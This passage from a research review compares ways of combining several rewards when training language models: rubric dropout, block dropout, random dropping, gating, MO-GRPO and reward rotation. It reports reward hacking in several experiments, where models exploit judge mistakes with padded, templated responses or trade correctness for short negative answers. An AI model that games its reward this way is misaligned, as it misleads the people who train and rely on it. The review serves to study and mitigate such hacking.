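| Medical, 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

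Dropout hardly changed each model's best score and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. On science, the 8B model lost 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so it still hacked the reward, but less. The share of wrongly credited criteria fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. The full-rubric reward on the training prompts stayed about the same, which suggests that dropout hadn't simply slowed all learning. The advantage persisted in the 8B runs that continued for two full passes through the data.

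The largest gains came on criteria that depend on some knowledge of the subject. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B model's pass rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% on science criteria that require a comparison, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% on medical criteria about communication. Late in training on the full science rubrics, every response reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

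### How far to trust the gains

Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and the researchers repeated only one of those runs, the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, no better than training with the full rubric. So the medical gains are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. The 8B science gains of six to seven points are harder to attribute to chance, and no model in the table scored lower with criteria dropped than with the full rubric.

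The same caution applies to tests of other dropout rates. On the 8B medical task, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave scores between 28.5% and 30.1%, and dropping 60% gave 27.7%. The researchers also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. It scored 27.0%, below the full rubric's 28.2%, and had the highest share of wrongly credited criteria. The researchers suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

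A variant called Block Dropout handles criteria that repeat one another. One rubric, about an elbow injury common in small children, has sixteen criteria, three of which say that the injury becomes rarer after about age five. If the software drops eight of the sixteen at random, it removes all three only one time in ten. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so it removes all three about half the time.

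Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model and subject. But the 2.8-point gap comes from the later run of each method on the 4B medical model. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

### Why noise might help

The proposed explanation is an analogy with dropout, which switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Similarly, a policy shouldn't be able to depend on a criterion that is often missing from the reward.

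To make this precise, let δ_k be a response's verdict on criterion k, either 1 or 0, minus the average verdict in its group. With weights w_k, the response leads its group by Σ w_k δ_k. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose f is 0.5 and half the group satisfies each criterion, so that δ_k is 0.5 for a response that satisfies it. With the full rubric, a response that leads on one criterion of weight 4 has a lead of 2, as does one that leads on four criteria of weight 1. Under dropout both leads average 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second. The researchers reason that noise slows learning, so training should progress more slowly towards responses that exploit one criterion than towards responses that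 are better across several criteria.

This reasoning applies to important requirements as well as shortcuts. In the medical rubric described earlier, the critical warning has weight 3 and the three easy criteria have weight 1 each. With the same δ, the warning adds three times as much variance as the easy criteria combined, so the noise should slow learning of the warning most. The researchers mention a version that never drops certain criteria, but they did not test it.

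The researchers also argue that a policy must answer the question to score reliably. A risk-averse agent would favor reliable scores, but plain policy gradient optimizes only the average reward. Noise could still change how fast a policy learns different habits, and GRPO adds a further effect because it divides by the standard deviation, which depends on which criteria remain. The researchers call their account an intuition, not an established mechanism, which seems right.

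### Three components that conflict

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested random dropping on the mathematics problems from their gating experiments. They rewarded three things at once: a correct answer, a response under 200 tokens, and a negative final answer, which is right for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows how often each model's responses met each condition.

| Training | 1.7B: correct | 1.7B: short | 1.7B: negative | 4B: correct | 4B: short | 4B: negative |
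|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 31.0% | 11.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 3.9% |
| Sum of all three | 1.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Random dropping | 1.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gating | 25.5% | 59.4% | 3.2% | 45.2% | 66.1% | 4.2% |

With both the summed reward and random dropping, the models first learned to write bare answers and then to make them negative. Both ended up less accurate than before training, but they earned far more total reward. The smaller model averaged about 2.02 out of 3, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on correctness. Paying one component at random would have preserved that advantage on average.

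Li and colleagues describe their dropping rule only for two components, so it is unclear what the software dropped in this test. If it always kept at least three criteria, as in the original method, it would have dropped nothing, which would explain why the two rows are identical. But two models that write only short negative answers would score about the same anyway.

The tests with two components are clearer. The software scored a random half of the groups on correctness alone and the other half on the average of correctness and the secondary component. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

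| Secondary component | Correctness only | Equal sum | Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | Random dropping | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, 1.7B | 31.0% | 11.9% | 15.5% | 16.6% | 13.7% |
| Brevity, 4B | 50.3% | 20.7% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 20.2% |
| Negative answers, 1.7B | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Negative answers, 4B | 50.3% | 3.4% | 49.2% | 48.8% | 2.0% |

Randomly dropping the secondary component worked about as well as giving it a tenth of the weight, and succeeded only where the smaller weight also did. This makes sense because both methods reduce the component's influence without removing it. When the model can't yet solve a problem, a group scored only on correctness contains no right answers and produces no update, but a group scored on both components still pushes the model towards brevity at full strength.

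Scoring on one randomly chosen component would protect correctness less than random dropping does, because it would also drop correctness half the time. MO-GRPO is probably the best guide to how this would perform, since its average update matches that of scoring the whole group on the same randomly chosen component. It failed in all four cases, including the one where random dropping worked.

### Why the findings differ

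Hacking means different things in the two experiments. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge makes mistakes, and the policy learns to write responses that the judge overrates. Li and colleagues used scores that measured exactly what they rewarded. Their models did write the short, negative answers that were rewarded, but failed by giving up correctness to do so. This is the hedging by sacrifice described earlier. Random dropping might make a judge's mistakes harder to exploit, but it doesn't remove the incentive to trade a hard component for easy ones.

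The components also conflict to different degrees. The 8B models trained on full rubrics satisfied about 95% to 98% of the weighted criteria on their training prompts, according to the training judge, so they could earn credit for clear language without losing credit for medical content. By contrast, a mathematical answer usually can't be both correct and negative, and the models struggled to solve hard problems in under 200 tokens.

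The conflict is worse when some components are harder to learn than others. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the weights during training. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, because models learned it quickly, while the weight on accuracy kept rising. Random dropping doesn't adjust in this way, so it is as likely to drop the component the model still needs to learn as the one it has already learned.

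Dropping half of a long rubric is also a much milder change than scoring on one criterion drawn at random. On a sample of science responses, a random half of the criteria preserved about 80% of the variance in the full reward, because many criteria overlap. If a rubric had 30 unrelated criteria with equal spread, a single criterion would preserve only one thirtieth of the variance. The gains in *Rubric Dropout* therefore come from a reward that still closely resembles the sum, and they provide little evidence about rewarding one random component at a time.

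### Training on one reward at a time

Older work on text generation comes closer to the lottery rule. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) trained a model to summarise news articles using two rewards. One measured whether a summary included the important words, and the other measured whether its sentences followed logically from a reference summary. Training alternated between the two rewards from one batch to the next to avoid choosing weights. This model did slightly better on most measures than models trained on either reward alone, but Pasunuru and Bansal did not compare it with a model trained on a weighted sum.

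Two years later, *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) replaced the fixed alternation with a bandit, an algorithm that learns from validation scores which reward to use next. One task was to write a question that a given passage answers. The three rewards measured overlap with a reference question, the chance that the two questions were paraphrases, and the chance that another model could answer the new question correctly. In a footnote, the paper reports a version that chose among the three rewards uniformly at random, which is a lottery without the scaling factor K.

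| Training | Overlap | Paraphrase | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.39 | 28.83 | 54.25 |
| Answerability only | 46.65 | 30.03 | 57.60 |
| Fixed alternation | 46.75 | 30.03 | 56.51 |
| Random choice | 46.75 | 30.04 | 56.56 |
| Bandit | 46.80 | 30.15 | 56.92 |

Random choice and fixed alternation gave almost identical results. The equivalence argument predicts this, because the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by their spread and both schedules use each reward equally often. It also predicts that an equal-weight sum would do about as well. Pasunuru and colleagues didn't test one because, they said, finding the best weights would take too many runs.

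*Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2024) compared training on one reward at a time with training on an average. T5-base, a small language model, was trained to write replies that reflect a client's feelings back to them, as a counsellor would. The three rewards were for fluency, coherence and the quality of the reflection. One version trained on each reward in turn for twenty steps, another used the DORB bandit, and a third used the equal average of all three rewards. The table shows each version's change from the model before reinforcement learning, averaged over five runs.

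| Training | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | −5.0% | +11.4% | +5.5% |
| One reward at a time, chosen by bandit | −3.0% | +9.5% | +5.4% |
| Equal average | +4.5% | +8.1% | +5.4% |

Training on one reward at a time improved fluency more but made the reflections worse. Two counselling experts rated samples from the bandit and the equal average, and preferred the average on both reflection and fluency. The equivalence argument doesn't easily explain this difference, because the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward, so the rotation and the average should push any given policy in the same direction overall. The difference may be because twenty consecutive steps on fluency can change the policy considerably before the other rewards have any effect. Drawing a new reward for every prompt would avoid such long runs.

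Random draws haven't become a standard way to combine rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reviews fixed and changing weights, constraints, Tchebycheff scalarisation and separate normalisation, but not drawing one objective at random. It also mentions policies that adapt to a user's stated preferences. Such a policy receives those preferences before it responds, so it has no hidden draw to hedge against.

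None of these studies compared scoring a model on only one randomly drawn component with scoring it on the sum. Pasunuru and colleagues tested a random draw without a sum, while Min and colleagues compared an equal average with a fixed rotation. None of the studies directly measured hedging, meaning how often a model chose a compromise like response C when a response with a higher total was available.
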